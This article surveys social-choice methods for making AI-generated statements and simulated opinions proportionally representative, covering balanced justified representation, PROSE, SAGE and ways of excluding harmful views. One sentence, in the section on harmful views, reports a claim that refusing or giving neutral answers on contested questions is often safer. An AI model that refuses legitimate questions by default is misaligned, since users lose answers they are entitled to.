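*Balanced justified representation* is stricter than ordinary justified representation because it takes the length of statements into account. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and there is room for 100 words. Two ten-word statements, one for each side, satisfy the ordinary criterion but make the two opinions look equally common. The balanced criterion assigns people to statements in proportion to length, so the majority's statements must take up 90 words.

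The guarantee weakens gradually if the language model writes imperfect statements. Boehmer and colleagues prove that if each statement attracts at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible one, the guarantee still holds for groups 25% larger than the size normally required. This result assumes that the model predicts people's agreement correctly.

In a pilot with hundreds of participants, Fish and colleagues used the original method to produce five statements representing US views on chatbot personalisation. PROSE, a system by Boehmer and colleagues, uses GPT-4o and needs only free text from each person. On four datasets drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion of city improvements, it did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

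### Simulating people when the model answers

Producing a slate this way takes many calls to a language model, which is too slow for a chatbot. *Simulation-augmented generation* (SAGE), which Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2026, simulates a few people for each question. If a user asks about compulsory military service, the model might simulate residents of the user's country describing what matters to them, then combine their views into one answer.

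In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which k simulations to consult. They adapt proportional justified representation to rewards. Under their version, if a group is large enough to claim ℓ places and every member values some omitted response at t or more, then at least ℓ of the chosen responses must each be worth t or more to some member of the group.

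The rule resembles the Method of Equal Shares, but it gradually lowers the reward at which a person counts as supporting a response. It selects a response as soon as the supporters' combined remaining budget is large enough.

The pool of simulations can be much smaller than the population. For eight billion people and ten places, the formula requires simulations of about 9,000 randomly chosen people, if groups must be four percentage points larger than usual to have a claim and the guarantee may fail 5% of the time. The selected responses may also fit people's preferences less well. The model represents preferences and responses as directions, with smaller angles between them meaning higher rewards. If every member of a group is within 10° of an omitted response, the theorem guarantees only responses within 40° of some member.

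Asking all 9,000 simulations for a response would still take a lot of compute. Kraiczy and colleagues train a less compute-intensive model to predict the direction of each response, use these predictions to choose k simulations, and ask only those.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on simulations of 310 participants in a discussion of the 2024 US campus protests, and of Reddit users who judge strangers' behaviour in personal conflicts. For every number of places from three to ten, the method met the criterion more often than random selection or k-means, a standard clustering method. Its success rate fell as the number of places grew. They suggest that this is because smaller groups then have a claim to representation, and prediction errors may affect those groups more.

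One test question was whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. About 80% of the simulated people leaned towards yes. With four places, a group needs 25% of the population to be entitled to one, so the opponents were not entitled to any. Random selection and k-means both included opponents, and both failed the criterion because they left supporters with too few places. Someone who wanted to see the range of reasonable views might well prefer these selections.

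### Harmful views, boundaries and simulated voters

Like any proportional rule, these methods can include harmful views in the set. How much this matters depends on how the system uses the set. A summary that reports a cruel view held by 10% of people informs its readers, whereas a system that picks models at random by weight would act on that view in a tenth of its conversations. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a calibrated ensemble, although apparently neutral answers can contain hidden bias.

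They also show that developers can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, but the guarantee on the remaining ensemble's error is weak. Suppose an ensemble has a typical error of one percentage point, and the best single function disagrees with 10% of annotators' judgments. If the developer removes every function that disagrees with more than 56% of the judgments, the theorem ensures only that the typical error will be at most 26 percentage points.

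Removing unpopular views is also a poor way to remove harmful ones. In the feedback example, the minority's function disagrees with 70% of judgments and the majority's with 30%. A developer who removed every function whose disagreement rate was more than twice the lowest would exclude the minority's, even though a preference for gentle feedback harms nobody. The same rule would keep a harmful view that had majority support.

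Someone has to decide which views are acceptable, which population to represent and how many places to provide. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each view, who judged it defensible and where those judges disagreed. They also suggest putting the same question to several well-sampled groups, to find out which views have support in all of them and which in only some. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable views would still be a choice, but people could see who made it and challenge it.

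A selection can represent simulated voters perfectly and still misrepresent the real people they simulate. Kraiczy and colleagues distinguish two errors. The angle α is between a person's preferences and their simulation's response, and the angle η is between that response and a cheaper model's prediction of it. If every member of a group is within an angle β of an omitted response, the guarantee is only that some member is within β + 2α + 4η of a selected response. If β and α are 10° and η is 5°, that bound is 50°.

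Kraiczy and colleagues could measure η but not α in their experiments, because they had no access to people's real preferences. The results therefore show how well the method represents simulated people. If the simulations are less accurate for some groups, those groups could lose influence even under a proportional rule. The researchers leave this problem to future work and warn against deploying their selection method without accurate simulations and other safeguards.

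Another approach is to ask real people only a few questions each. *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data* (Huang, Kehne and Yang, 2026) studies elections with too many candidates for anyone to judge them all, such as online discussions with tens of thousands of statements. If there are only s types of voter, an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the approval profile by asking each person about s candidates. If the candidates lie on a line and each person approves an unbroken stretch of it, asking about two at a time is enough to satisfy a strengthened version of extended justified representation. These methods need a fixed list of candidates, so they cannot replace predictions about statements that a language model has yet to write, but participants could still vote on the finished slate.
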